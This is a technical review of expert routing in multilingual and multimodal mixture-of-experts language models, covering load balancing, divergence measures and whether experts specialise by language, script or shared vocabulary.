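# Language and Modality Specialisation of Experts in Multilingual and Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts Models

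## How mixture-of-experts models route tokens, and what it means for an expert to specialise

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Zheng, Liang and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (2026). Its appeal today is that developers can give a language model far more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without a matching rise in the computation needed for each word.

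Anyone who has the model's weights can also log which experts process each piece of a Bengali text, then compare that log with logs for English text or photographs. Researchers who do this find experts that mainly process certain languages, scripts or kinds of input, and call them specialised. How strong a claim this is depends on what the logs contain, so this section first explains how routing works.

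### One token through one layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector at any point is called the token's hidden state. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A dense model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several feed-forward networks, called experts, each with its own weights. A router, a small learned function, scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones. All tokens use the same attention weights, so two languages with no experts in common would still share those weights.

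Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a good example because researchers often use it to study multilingual routing. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, 8 of which process any given token, and its training text covers 119 languages and dialects. Its model card lists 30.5 billion parameters, with 3.3 billion active per token. *Function Over Form* (2026), a study that trains models on the same architecture, reports a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and an inner width of 768 for each expert. With three weight matrices per expert, the experts hold about 29 billion parameters, nearly the whole model. There are 6,144 experts across the 48 layers, and 384 of them process each token. Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so expert 77 in one layer is unrelated to expert 77 in the next.

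Take one token that arrives at one layer's router with hidden state $h$. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, set out the steps. The router multiplies $h$ by a learned matrix $W$ with one row per expert, which yields 128 scores:

$$g = W h$$

The layer keeps the 8 experts with the highest scores. Call this set $S$. A softmax then turns the eight scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

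$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{g_j}}, \qquad i \in S$$

Each selected expert $f_i$ processes $h$, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the results to what came in:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \, f_i(h)$$

Chen and colleagues leave out the residual connection, the lone $h$ at the front. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes it, though all these formulas skip a normalisation step. Because of the residual connection, experts only add a correction to a vector that would continue through the model without them.

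If a router selects two of four experts, and their scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two use no compute and add nothing to the output. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting, which here gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Dividing the first two by their sum restores 0.73 and 0.27, so the order doesn't affect the output, provided the model rescales the weights. It does affect statistics collected from the weights, because the full softmax gives some weight to experts that never ran.

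### Two baselines for even use

Papers measure how often an expert is used either as the share of tokens that activate it or as its share of all expert selections. If the router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts and spreads tokens evenly, each expert is active on 8/128 of the tokens, or 6.25%. Because the router makes eight selections per token, the same expert receives 1/128 of all selections, or 0.78%.

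Chen and colleagues count in tokens. Their routing frequency for expert $i$ and language $\ell$ is the share of that language's tokens $D_\ell$ for which the expert is among the selected ones:

$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_\ell|} \sum_{x \in D_\ell} \mathbb{1}[\, i \in S(x)\,]$$

These frequencies sum to 8 over the 128 experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), a study of how the choice of training algorithm affects routing, instead defines an expert's load as its share of all selections, and those shares sum to 1. Confusing the two measures gives an error of a factor of eight. For example, an expert that is active on 5% of Bengali tokens is used slightly less than it would be under even routing, while one that receives 5% of Bengali selections gets 6.4 times its even share and is active on 40% of the tokens.

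Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compare whole languages by averaging the softmax weights of all experts, selected or not, because activation counts gave sharper and noisier distributions. To identify individual experts, they count activations instead.

| Quantity, for one expert in one layer | Sum over 128 experts | Value if routing is even |
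|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the expert is active | 8 | 6.25% |
| Share of all selections that go to the expert | 1 | 0.78% |
| Average softmax weight over all experts | 1 | 0.78% |

The last two rows have the same baseline but can give different results. For example, an expert that regularly ranks ninth can have a fairly high average weight without ever being selected.

### Load balancing and always-on experts

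Routers do not use experts evenly without help. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The remaining experts then receive too little training signal to become useful, while the overused ones become hardware bottlenecks. The imbalance also reinforces itself, since an expert that gets more tokens gets more updates. Developers counter it with load balancing, which they do in two main ways.

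The older way adds a term to the training loss. In the form that Dai and colleagues use, with $E$ experts,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the expert's share of selections divided by its fair share, $P_i$ is its average softmax weight, and the coefficient $\alpha$ (unrelated to the mixing weights above) sets the strength of the pressure. Under even routing every $f_i$ is 1 and the sum is 1. If all tokens went to the same 8 of 128 experts, with equal weights, the sum would be 16. The count $f_i$ has no gradient, so the pressure works through $P_i$: training pushes down the weight of each expert in proportion to how busy it is.

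The effect of the loss depends on which tokens are counted. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most training software computes the loss separately for each micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one device handles at a time. These sequences often come from a single domain, so the loss pushes the router towards close to even use of the experts within every document. They instead pool the counts across the global batch, which in their experiments holds 512 or 1,024 sequences. The router can then send a stretch of Bengali to a few experts without penalty, as long as other text fills the rest, and Qiu and colleagues report clearer specialisation by subject under this version. Qwen3 uses this version, so the 6.25% baseline is a target for the training mixture as a whole, and the loss does not hold Bengali text alone to that figure.

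The newer way leaves the loss alone. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert an adjustable bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The layer adds the bias to the expert's score when it makes the selection. After each training step, the bias moves by a small fixed amount $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

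Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert has just received and $\bar{c}$ is the average over experts. Overused experts become slightly harder to select and underused ones slightly easier. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with each method. On held-out text, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than an even split would give it with the loss term, and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also slightly lower with the bias, at 9.50 against 9.56.

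The bias affects which experts run but not their mixing weights, so an expert can be selected because of the bias even when its own score would have been too low. Selection counts and average scores from routing logs can therefore give different descriptions of the same model, and a paper has to specify which one it reports.

Some models also contain always-on experts, which process every token whatever the router computes. Dai and colleagues introduced them into their design with an argument about redundancy. If many kinds of text need the same common knowledge, several experts will each learn a copy of it. An expert that sees everything can hold that knowledge once and leave the others free for narrower material. A layer with one always-on expert $f_0$ and a selection bias, as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* writes it, computes

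$$y = f_0(x) + \sum_{i \in S(x)} \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S(x)} s_j} \, f_i(x), \qquad S(x) = \text{Top}_k(s_i + b_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the router's score after a sigmoid, a function that squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1.

Routing logs do not cover the always-on expert $f_0$, so two languages could share a lot of computation through it even when their routing looks quite separate. Qwen3 has no always-on experts, so this complication does not affect most of what follows. Developers disagree about whether always-on experts are useful. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that adding one to a scaled-down relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B brought no measurable gain in quality and slowed the model down. Mellum2's developers also liked the bias method of balancing in short trials, but kept the loss term because existing software for running Qwen3-style models supports it.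 Software compatibility can therefore determine which balancing method a model uses.

### How images reach the same experts

A model that accepts images usually processes them with the same layers it uses for text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The model cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into the same kind of vector that represents a word, and feeds these image tokens in along with the text tokens. The formulas above then apply unchanged, with the router scoring the experts from each token's hidden state. Any difference in how it treats image and text tokens comes from differences in their hidden states.

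Models differ in how much they process an image before routing its tokens. Zheng and colleagues distinguish models that keep a separate vision encoder in front of the language layers, such as DeepSeek-VL2, Kimi K2.5 and InternVL3.5, from models that fuse text and vision early, such as Qwen3.5 and Llama 4. A separate encoder does much of the visual processing before the first router, so a shortage of vision-exclusive experts in the language layers would not mean that the model lacks specialised visual machinery. Zheng and colleagues also describe designs in which developers assign experts to modalities by rule, so finding that separation in the routing logs would not be a new result.

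### Four things that "specialises in Bengali" can mean

If a researcher reports that an expert in layer 3 specialises in Bengali, the weakest reading is that the router often sends Bengali tokens to it. Routing counts on Bengali text can establish this, given something to compare them with. The even baseline of 6.25% is a poor comparison by itself, because an expert that handles commas or digits may be far above it in every language. Bandarkar and colleagues subtract the expert's activity on a baseline text from its activity on the text of interest, and in one analysis of Qwen3 they flag experts for which the difference exceeds 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Using parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, keeps differences in subject matter from affecting such comparisons.

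A stronger claim is that other languages rarely use the expert. Chen and colleagues test this by dividing an expert's frequency in one language by the sum of its frequencies in all the languages they study:

$$W_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}}$$

They call the expert language-exclusive if this ratio exceeds a threshold $\theta$ for some language, and language-shared if no language reaches that level. They apply the test only to experts that rank among the most used for at least one language, which excludes experts that receive very few tokens. The result depends on which languages are included. For example, an expert that is active on 30% of Bengali tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of nine other languages would have a Bengali ratio of 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63, and would count as Bengali-exclusive at a threshold of 0.5. If Assamese, a close relative in nearly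 the same script, were added and the expert were active on 25% of its tokens, the Bengali ratio would fall to about 0.41 and the expert would become language-shared, even though the model had not changed.

Neither count shows that the model's performance in Bengali depends on the expert. Testing that requires removing the expert and measuring what gets worse. Chen and colleagues do this by replacing the expert's score with −10⁹, so that it is never selected. The layer still selects eight experts, so the next one in the ranking takes its place. If little changes, the removed expert may have contributed little, or its replacement may do the same job. If performance in Bengali collapses, removing other experts might have done equal damage, so Chen and colleagues also remove the experts exclusive to other languages for comparison. Performance in Bengali may also depend most on an expert that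 every language uses.

The most ambitious claim is that an expert computes something particular to Bengali, such as its verb endings. Dai and colleagues mean something similar when they define specialisation as "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". A routing log cannot establish this, because it records which tokens reach an expert but not what the expert does with them. Two experts could serve entirely different languages and perform the same operation. Dai and colleagues worry about this kind of redundancy, in which several experts each learn the same common knowledge, and load balancing may encourage it. Ablation helps only a little, since removing an expert that serves only Bengali would harm the model's Bengali even if that expert performed a general-purpose operation. Better evidence comes from comparing what experts do to matched inputs, or from steering, in which a researcher changes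 the router's scores so that tokens go to different experts. If the model handles Bengali tokens just as well when they go to experts that usually serve English, it is hard to argue that their usual experts hold something only Bengali needs.

### What dense models lead one to expect

Work on dense models suggests where in a network experts should specialise. Bandarkar and colleagues summarise a series of studies in which early layers process the surface form of a language, middle layers work on representations that languages share, and late layers turn the result back into words of the output language. Wu and colleagues extend the finding about middle layers to code, arithmetic, images and sound. Their semantic hub hypothesis holds that inputs with the same meaning lie near one another in the middle layers, whatever their language or modality. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences,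 translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers, and two vision-language models showed the same for images and their captions. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its hidden states between roughly layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. The shared space also affects the model's output. Adding the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" while Llama-3 continued a Spanish or Chinese text shifted the sentiment about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. Since a router computes its scores from the hidden state, translations should reach similar experts in the middle layers and different ones in the early and late layers, and Bandarkar and colleagues find roughly this pattern in real routers. The similarity between translations did not guarantee this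 result, because Wu and colleagues show only that translations are closer to each other than unrelated sentences are. Every hidden state could still contain a trace of the language, and a router could have learned to sort tokens by that trace.

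## Routing statistics across languages, layer by layer

The first researchers to log routing in multilingual models found little separation by language. Two early studies, both from Google, used encoder-decoder models, an older design in which one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the whole input and a second, the decoder, generates the output token by token. Most current language models, including Qwen3, use a single stack for both.

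### Two early results

In *Beyond Distillation*, Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a translation model on 25 billion sentence pairs that link English with about a hundred other languages. Each mixture-of-experts layer had 128 experts, and the router sent every token to two of them. They held content constant by testing the model on nearly 3,000 sentences with the same meaning in every language, and logged which experts each token reached.

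When the model translated out of English, the decoder's last layer sent the tokens of each target language slightly more often to a few particular experts. When it translated into English, this difference between languages disappeared, and tokens from all language pairs went slightly more often to the same experts. In the encoder's last layer, the experts used slightly more often were also the same for every source language. The encoder's first layer showed no clear pattern.

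In an appendix experiment where the source was always English and the target varied, the encoder's tokens also showed slight preferences by target language. For each English sentence, the encoder's input differed only in a marker at the front that named the target language. Routing in this model therefore followed the target language in both the encoder and the decoder and hardly depended on the source language, so the pattern is not simply a difference between decoders and encoders.

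Kudugunta and colleagues then built the decoder's routing patterns into the design by training models whose decoder picks experts by target language alone, so that every token of a translation into German goes to the same experts. On a public collection of 30 translation directions, with 32 experts per layer, this design averaged 23.6 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100), against 22.6 for ordinary routing by token. When they instead fixed the encoder's experts by target language and let the decoder route by token, the score was 22.3. On the larger dataset, fixing the decoder's experts gave slightly better scores when translating from English (20.8 against 20.5) but worse scores when translating into English (34.9 against 36.3). The lower score into English makes sense, since all translation into English then has to go through the same two experts in each decoder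 layer.

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, studied a model trained to fill in blanked-out stretches of multilingual web text. Its encoder had six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts each. The researchers passed a batch of text through the model and read the tokens that each expert received. Some experts mostly handled numbers, others proper names, and others the placeholders for the blanks. One received prepositions and conjunctions from several languages, including English "for" and French "pour". English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens went to the same experts indiscriminately, and the researchers concluded that the experts specialise, "but not by language".

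They attribute this to load balancing within small groups, usually of two to four text sequences. As with balancing by micro-batch, the router can't reserve experts for one language without a penalty. A cap on tokens per expert limits specialisation further. In the multilingual runs they used to study training stability, an expert could take at most 1.25 times its even share, which comes to 80 tokens for a group of 2,048 tokens and 32 experts. Even an expert devoted to Japanese could then process only 80 of the tokens in an all-Japanese group.

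### What could explain the change

In newer models, languages clearly differ in the experts they use, especially in the early and late layers. The move from encoder-decoder models to single-stack models explains at most part of this. The late layers of a single-stack model have to produce the next word in a particular language, much as a decoder does, so the differences there are consistent with the language preferences Kudugunta and colleagues found in the decoder. But the early layers process input text, as an encoder does, and the older encoders showed almost no separation by input language.

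The number of experts probably doesn't explain why some models separate languages more than others. Kudugunta and colleagues' model had 128 experts per layer and showed only slight language preferences, while a newer model with 16 per layer separates languages in most of its outer layers. The position of the first router could matter more. Zoph and colleagues' model has experts only in every fourth layer, so its first router may score hidden states that dense layers have already processed. Qwen3 has a router in its first layer.

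Zoph and colleagues offer balancing as the explanation, and it fits Qwen3, whose developers balance over a much larger pool of text. Zoph and colleagues also tried balancing over the global batch, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse, and they don't report how it changed routing by language. A proper test would be to train the same model with each kind of balancing on the same multilingual text and compare the routing.

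The studies also measured different things. Reading through the tokens routed to an expert reveals obvious themes but can easily miss differences of degree. If an expert is active on 12% of Japanese tokens and 4% of English ones, it looks multilingual because its token list contains both languages, even though it is active three times as often on Japanese. A numerical comparison of routing distributions would show this difference. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the method, but finding out how much would require applying the newer measure to the older models.

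### Measuring how far two languages diverge

The newer measure comes from Bandarkar and colleagues, published at ICLR 2026. They used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences on many topics translated into about 200 languages, to compare English with twelve other languages: Arabic, Assamese, Bambara, Bengali, Chinese, French, Hindi, Lithuanian, Odia, Persian, Serbian and Thai. They logged routing in four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and OLMoE, a smaller and older model trained only on English.

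A sentence and its translation have different numbers of tokens in a different order, so one can't compare them token by token. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore average over the sentence. If $p_t$ is the router's softmax over all $E$ experts for token $t$, and the sentence has $L$ tokens, its routing distribution in that layer is

$$q = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t$$

They considered using only the last token's routing weights, as researchers sometimes do with hidden states, but these weights change too much with part of speech and token type for one token to represent a sentence.

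The next step compares the English distribution $q^{(1)}$ with the distribution for the translation, $q^{(2)}$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each lies from the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q^{(1)} + q^{(2)})$:

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{E} q^{(1)}_i \log \frac{q^{(1)}_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{E} q^{(2)}_i \log \frac{q^{(2)}_i}{m_i}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that have no experts in common.

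In a layer with four experts, an English sentence might have the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and its translation (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5). Their average is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and the divergence is about 0.29 bits. In another layer, the two distributions might be (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2). Only a tenth of the weight moves from the second expert to the third, and the divergence is about 0.015 bits, a twentieth of the first layer's.

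Bandarkar and colleagues don't use this value directly, because it depends strongly on how concentrated the distributions are, and routing becomes more concentrated from layer to layer. They divide it by a factor based on the entropy $H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, which here measures the spread of a sentence's average weights over the experts:

$$D_{H\text{-}JS} = \frac{D_{JS}}{F}, \qquad F = \log E - \frac{1}{2}\left(H(q^{(1)}) + H(q^{(2)})\right)$$

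This choice of $F$ keeps the normalised value between 0 and 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence equals $H(m)$ minus the average entropy of the two distributions, and $H(m)$ can't exceed $\log E$, so the divergence can't exceed $F$. Averaging the normalised value over all sentence pairs gives one number for each language and layer.

In the four-expert examples, $F$ is about 0.31 bits for the first pair and 0.029 for the second, so the normalised divergences are 0.91 and 0.50. Normalisation therefore reduces the ratio between the two divergences from twenty to one to less than two to one. Two nearly even distributions can differ only slightly in absolute terms, and dividing by a tiny $F$ magnifies that difference. Routing is most spread out in the early layers, so normalisation could make languages look more separate there than they are.

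In the late layers, the normalisation instead biases the divergence downward. The raw divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but with 128 experts $F$ can. If both distributions had an entropy of 5 bits, for example, $F$ would be 2 bits and the normalised value could not exceed 0.5. High divergence in the late layers is therefore a conservative finding, but high divergence in the early layers needs support from a measure without the normalisation. Chen and colleagues' results, described below, provide that support for Qwen3.

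The measure would also be slightly above zero even for two English sentences with the same meaning, so the shape of the curve across layers is more informative than its height.

### The U-shaped profile and its exceptions

In Qwen3, routing for all twelve languages diverges strongly from English in the first and last layers and much less in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve across depth. The other models show the same general pattern, with exceptions. The fourth column of the table gives the range of middle layers that Bandarkar and colleagues chose from these curves for later experiments.

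| Model | Layers | Experts per layer (active per token) | Middle zone | Divergence from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 (8) | 8 to 35 | Clear U for all twelve languages |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 (4) | 4 to 19 | Clear U, higher in the first layers than in the last |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 (2) | 8 to 17 | U only without the first two layers |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 (8) | none given | U for French and Chinese, but not for most languages |

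The share of layers counted as "middle" varies by model, from less than a third in Phi-3.5-MoE to more than half in Qwen3 and two thirds in GPT-OSS-20B.

OLMoE is an exception. It performs reasonably well in French and Chinese but poorly in most of the other languages, and the U appears for the languages it can handle. Bambara, a West African language on which all four models perform close to chance, fits the same pattern, with high divergence at every depth. A model therefore needs some competence in a language before its middle layers route that language like English.

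Bandarkar and colleagues find much the same U-shaped curves when they measure divergence from Chinese or French instead of English, but the curves flatten when the reference language has less training data. Related languages diverge less from each other than unrelated ones do, even in the middle layers.

The first layer of Phi-3.5-MoE sends all languages to the same few experts, so divergence there is very low. Bandarkar and colleagues can only guess that poor load balancing is the cause. A router that ignores most of its input also gives low divergence, so low divergence alone doesn't show that a layer has extracted a meaning common to all the languages. To read the dip in the middle layers that way, we need some further sign that the routers there respond to content.

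### Subject matter and language

Bandarkar and colleagues measured how far the routing of English mathematics problems and English medical instructions diverges from that of the general English sentences in FLORES. The divergence is highest in the middle layers, the reverse of the pattern for languages. Routers in those layers therefore route different kinds of text differently, rather than sending everything to the same experts.

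The effect is weaker than the one for languages, and the comparison is less controlled. A sentence and its translation share their content, but a mathematics problem has no matching general sentence. The mathematical and medical texts are also instructions, while FLORES consists of ordinary prose, so part of the divergence may come from the format rather than the subject.

Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for the individual experts behind these patterns by measuring how each expert's activity differed from its activity on a baseline text. In any one layer, most experts' differences are at or slightly below zero, and a few are large and positive. In one layer, for example, three experts stand out when Swahili is compared with English. This imbalance arises because every token activates the same number of experts, so the differences in a layer must sum to zero, and a few large gains have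 to come with many small losses.

Bandarkar and colleagues call an expert multilingual if the difference exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3, for at least one language. Qwen3 has multilingual experts at all depths, but fewer in the middle layers, where their differences are also smaller. The experts for mathematics and medicine are spread more evenly across the layers and generally have smaller differences. At a threshold of 0.3 or above, no expert in any of the four models is both multilingual and specialised in mathematics or medicine. Bandarkar and colleagues call this a very convincing display of modularity, and relate it to the proposal that language models' command of a language is separate from their ability to reason.

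The lack of overlap is less convincing given the counts for GPT-OSS-20B, where 9 of the 768 experts count as mathematical and 63 as multilingual. Nine experts drawn at random from the 768 would include none of the 63 about 46% of the time, so the empty overlap in this model could easily be due to chance. Finding no overlap in four models is stronger evidence than finding none in one, but how much stronger depends on the size of the sets, and the claim does not extend to thresholds below 0.3. The opposite profiles across layers are better evidence that language and subject matter affect routing in different layers.

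### Fewer experts for other languages in the last layers

Divergence shows that other languages use different experts from English in the last layers, but not how many experts they use. Bandarkar and colleagues examine this in two ways, and both suggest that the number is small.

The first is the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, averaged over all tokens. It is high when the router gives many experts similar scores. It falls with depth in every language, but much faster for languages other than English, with a sharp drop in the final layer. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that a small set of experts specialises in generating non-English text, while the router can choose among more experts for English.

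They illustrate the drop with OLMoE, which is a weak example for this explanation because it was trained only on English. That training did little to encourage experts for writing other languages, and the router may instead group all unfamiliar text together.

The second measure asks whether tokens in the same sentence go to the same experts. Bandarkar and colleagues draw 500 random pairs of tokens from each sentence and compute the Jaccard similarity of their sets of active experts $A$ and $B$:

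$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Phi-3.5-MoE activates two of its 16 experts per token, so the similarity between two tokens is 0 if they share no expert, 1/3 if they share one, and 1 if they share both. Choosing each token's experts at random would give an average of about 0.09.

In all the models, routing agreement between tokens of the same sentence is generally higher in other languages than in English, and the gap becomes large in the last layers. Agreement is highest for the languages with the least training data. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to training on mostly English text with a balancing loss, which spreads English over many experts and leaves few for other languages. Tokenisation could also contribute. If the vocabulary splits words in an uncommon script into single characters or bytes, the tokens of a sentence resemble one another more than English words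 do, so a router may send them to the same experts.

Chen and colleagues find a similar ranking in Qwen3 with a different entropy, calculated from each expert's share of a language's selections in a layer. It measures how widely the language's tokens are spread over the experts overall, so it can be high even if the router's probabilities for each token are concentrated on a few experts. English and Chinese, which have the most training data, have the widest spread, followed by languages such as German and Japanese. Bengali and Swahili have a much narrower spread. For all these languages, the spread stays fairly stable through the early and middle layers and narrows towards the top.

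### Language-exclusive experts in Qwen3

Chen and colleagues study only Qwen3-30B-A3B, but in more detail. They divide ten languages into dominant (English and Chinese), high-resource (German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic) and low-resource (Bengali and Swahili). The text comes from Belebele, a reading comprehension test with 900 questions in each language.

The routing similarity of two languages in a layer is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher values mean more similar routing. The measure uses the experts that actually ran, pools the tokens of the whole test, and does not normalise for entropy. The formula needs shares that sum to 1, so the routing frequencies must first be divided by 8. The similarity between English, Chinese and Arabic is highest in the middle layers and lower in the layers before and after. Nine language pairs in the appendix show the same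 pattern, though it is flatter for related languages.

The raw divergence is also high in the early layers, so the normalisation did not create the left arm of the U. Both groups studied Qwen3, and the passages in Belebele come from FLORES, so their agreement adds no evidence about other models. The evidence from other developers' models still comes only from the other three models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied.

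Chen and colleagues also count the experts that mostly serve one language. For each language and layer, they take the 15 most used of the 128 experts. They count an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounts for more than 0.4 of the expert's routing frequencies summed over all ten languages. If all ten used the expert equally, each would account for 0.1. For almost every language, the number of exclusive experts is fairly high in the early layers, drops in the middle and rises again towards the end, following the same U shape as the divergence.

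Chen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which group has the most exclusive experts. In the main text, they state that the dominant languages have the most, that the high-resource languages have remarkably few, and that the low-resource languages rely on them more heavily. In the appendix, they state that the low-resource languages have the most. Both passages describe charts without giving counts. The main text refers to averages per layer for each group and the appendix to totals over all layers for each language, but a total over 48 layers is just 48 times the average, so this difference cannot reverse the order of the groups. The accounts may differ because a single language with a very high total, such as Swahili, leads the individual ranking while its group comes second, but this is only a guess. In both passages, low-resource languages have more exclusive experts than high-resource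 ones.

The conflict affects how to interpret the counts of exclusive experts. Chen and colleagues argue that high-resource languages do well because they share experts with the dominant languages, and that low-resource languages do badly partly because they remain outside this shared pool. If English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts, then having many is not by itself a sign of weak performance. It could reflect abundant training data for English and Chinese but poor integration for low-resource languages. If Bengali and Swahili have the most, the relationship may be simpler, with more exclusive experts going with worse performance.

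Even the finding common to the passages depends partly on how they define an exclusive expert. With a threshold of 0.4, an expert can be exclusive to two languages. For example, if only Chinese and Japanese use an expert, and they use it equally, each scores 0.5. If three languages use it equally, each scores 0.33 and the expert counts as shared. The set includes English, Spanish, French and German, so experts that serve several European languages are not counted as exclusive, whereas Bengali and Swahili have no close relatives among the ten languages.

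Concentrated routing also raises the count of exclusive experts. Each language's routing frequencies sum to 8 in each layer, so a language that relies on fewer experts must use them more heavily, which raises its scores on them. Chen and colleagues' entropy results show that Bengali and Swahili have the most concentrated routing, so their larger number of exclusive experts is partly another measure of that concentration. Repeating the count with a threshold above 0.5, and with a close relative of every language in the set, would show how much of the gap between the groups remains.

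## Whether routing follows language, script or shared tokens

An expert that mostly processes Bengali text may be responding to something other than the language. Bengali also has its own script, its tokens come from a different part of the vocabulary than English tokens, and its words usually take more tokens each. An expert could respond to any of these and still count as Bengali-exclusive.

Tokenisation could produce such an expert almost by itself. Many tokenisers split text that their vocabulary doesn't cover into single bytes. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores each Bengali character as three bytes, the first of which is always the same. If a tokeniser split Bengali entirely into bytes, nearly a third of all tokens would be that one byte. An expert that processed only this byte would be active on almost a third of Bengali tokens and on practically no English ones. It would be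 just as active on Hindi and Thai, whose characters start with the same byte, but it would look like a Bengali expert in a study that didn't include those languages. The effect is weaker in practice because tokenisers merge common sequences into longer tokens. It is probably strongest for low-resource languages, which have the fewest tokens of their own.

### Evidence for script and shared vocabulary

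Chen and colleagues found that languages form clusters with similar routing in Qwen3, and that these clusters follow language family or writing system. Russian and Ukrainian route alike, but they are related and both use Cyrillic, so either explanation fits. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated, but Japanese borrows many Chinese characters, and the two languages also fall into one cluster. This points to script, to the tokens they share because of it, or to the many borrowed words that have similar meanings in both languages.

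Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, tested whether languages that share more tokens are routed more similarly. They trained OLMoE further on seven languages, then compared its final-layer routing across those seven and seven others, using 500 documents per language. They measured vocabulary overlap by tokenising the same Bible chapters in each language and comparing the tokens. Language pairs with more overlap had lower routing divergence (rank correlation −0.56). Geography, sound systems, syntax and language family predicted routing less well, with absolute correlations of 0.46, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.11.

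Vocabulary overlap is thus the best single predictor tested, but it leaves more than two thirds of the variation in ranks unexplained. Its lead over geography may also be due to chance. Each of the 14 languages appears in 13 of the 91 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate the result with two language pairs. Hindi and Marathi share roughly 90% of their tokens and are routed very similarly. English and Dutch share about 9% and are routed differently, although they are related and use the same alphabet. English and Dutch are a weak example, because this model also routes English differently from many other languages.

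Overlap also means something different in each pair. OLMoE has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and was trained mostly on English, so it probably has few tokens for whole Hindi or Marathi words. If its tokeniser splits both languages into the same small set of characters and bytes, their 90% overlap mainly reflects their common script. Spanish and Catalan share an alphabet and many words but overlap by only about 20%.

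Two other pairs in the set would separate script from language better. Hindi and Urdu are nearly one spoken language written in two scripts, while Urdu and Arabic share most of a script but are unrelated. Khandelwal and colleagues mistakenly describe Urdu and Arabic as members of one family, and don't discuss how routing compares within either pair.

The correlation also applies only to the final layer, which helps choose the next token, so shared tokens should matter more there than in the middle of the model.

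### Evidence for something beyond script

Swahili shows that script can't be the whole explanation. It shares the Latin alphabet with English, German, Spanish and French, yet Chen and colleagues find experts exclusive to Swahili when they compare it with these and other languages. Those experts might respond to tokens that only Swahili uses, or the model may have had too little Swahili text to learn to share experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) supports the second possibility. It reports the same uneven use of experts in Hebrew and Japanese, which have unrelated scripts and grammars, and links this to a lack of training text.

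Bandarkar and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing Modern Standard Arabic in its usual script with Arabic in Latin letters. The two versions share few tokens, yet in its middle layers the model routed them much more similarly than it routed unrelated pairs such as Bengali and French or Odia and Serbian. Those pairs also differ in script, and all the texts are translations of the same sentences, so neither script nor content explains why the Arabic versions are closer. The most likely explanation is that the model recognises some of the same words and grammar in both alphabets. Comparing Romanised Arabic with an unrelated language in Latin letters would show whether language affects routing more than script does.

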